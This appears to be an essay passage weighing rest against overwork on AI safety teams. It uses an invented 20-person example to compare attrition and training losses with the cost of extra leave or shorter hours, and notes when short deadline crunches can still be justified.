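Some people in AI safety object that rest is a luxury if a catastrophe could be a few years away. Whether they are right depends partly on how many people quit because of overwork and how long it takes to replace them.

In an invented example, a team of 20 people provides 240 months of work a year. Each person who leaves is replaced at once, but the newcomer contributes nothing during nine months of training.

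| | 10% attrition | 25% attrition |
|---|---|---|
| People who leave each year | 2 | 5 |
| Months of work lost to training | 18 | 45 |
| Share of the team's work lost | 7.5% | 18.75% |

The team loses an extra 27 months of work a year to the higher attrition, equivalent to more than two full-time people. If the director gave everyone two extra weeks of leave, the team would lose 40 weeks, or about nine months, of work. Preventing one departure a year would make up for that, or two if newcomers work at half speed while they train.

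A large cut in hours is harder to justify in this way. Cutting the team's week from 60 hours to 50 would lose a sixth of its hours, or 40 months of work a year. Even if attrition fell from 25% to 10%, the team would regain only 27 of those months. It would get more done overall only if each of the last ten hours of the week had produced less than about two-thirds as much as an average hour. That is plausible for someone checking code at eleven at night, but the director would have to find out whether it is true of the team.

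The example's least certain assumption is that rest keeps people from leaving. The burnout trials mostly measured exhaustion, not departures. *Workplace Mental Health Programs for Healthcare Workers* describes a trial in American clinics in which less time pressure was associated with less burnout and a weaker intention to leave. That is encouraging, but stated intentions can miss departures, since many young public health workers left without having said they planned to.

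The objection still holds when the deadline is real and close. A testing team may have only six weeks before a dangerous model goes on sale. If someone burns out and resigns in week ten, that doesn't reduce what the team achieved by the deadline, and a replacement who needs nine months to become productive couldn't have helped, so working weekends may be the right decision. The objection also holds if newcomers need little training, or if the extra rest wouldn't have persuaded anyone to stay.

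Asking staff to work intensely for a short period fails when every deadline is followed by another. A company that releases a new model every two months can call each round of tests an emergency, but by the third round, the loss of staff who left after the first has started to slow the work. A director who asks for six hard weeks should set an end date and book the staff's time off before the six weeks begin.
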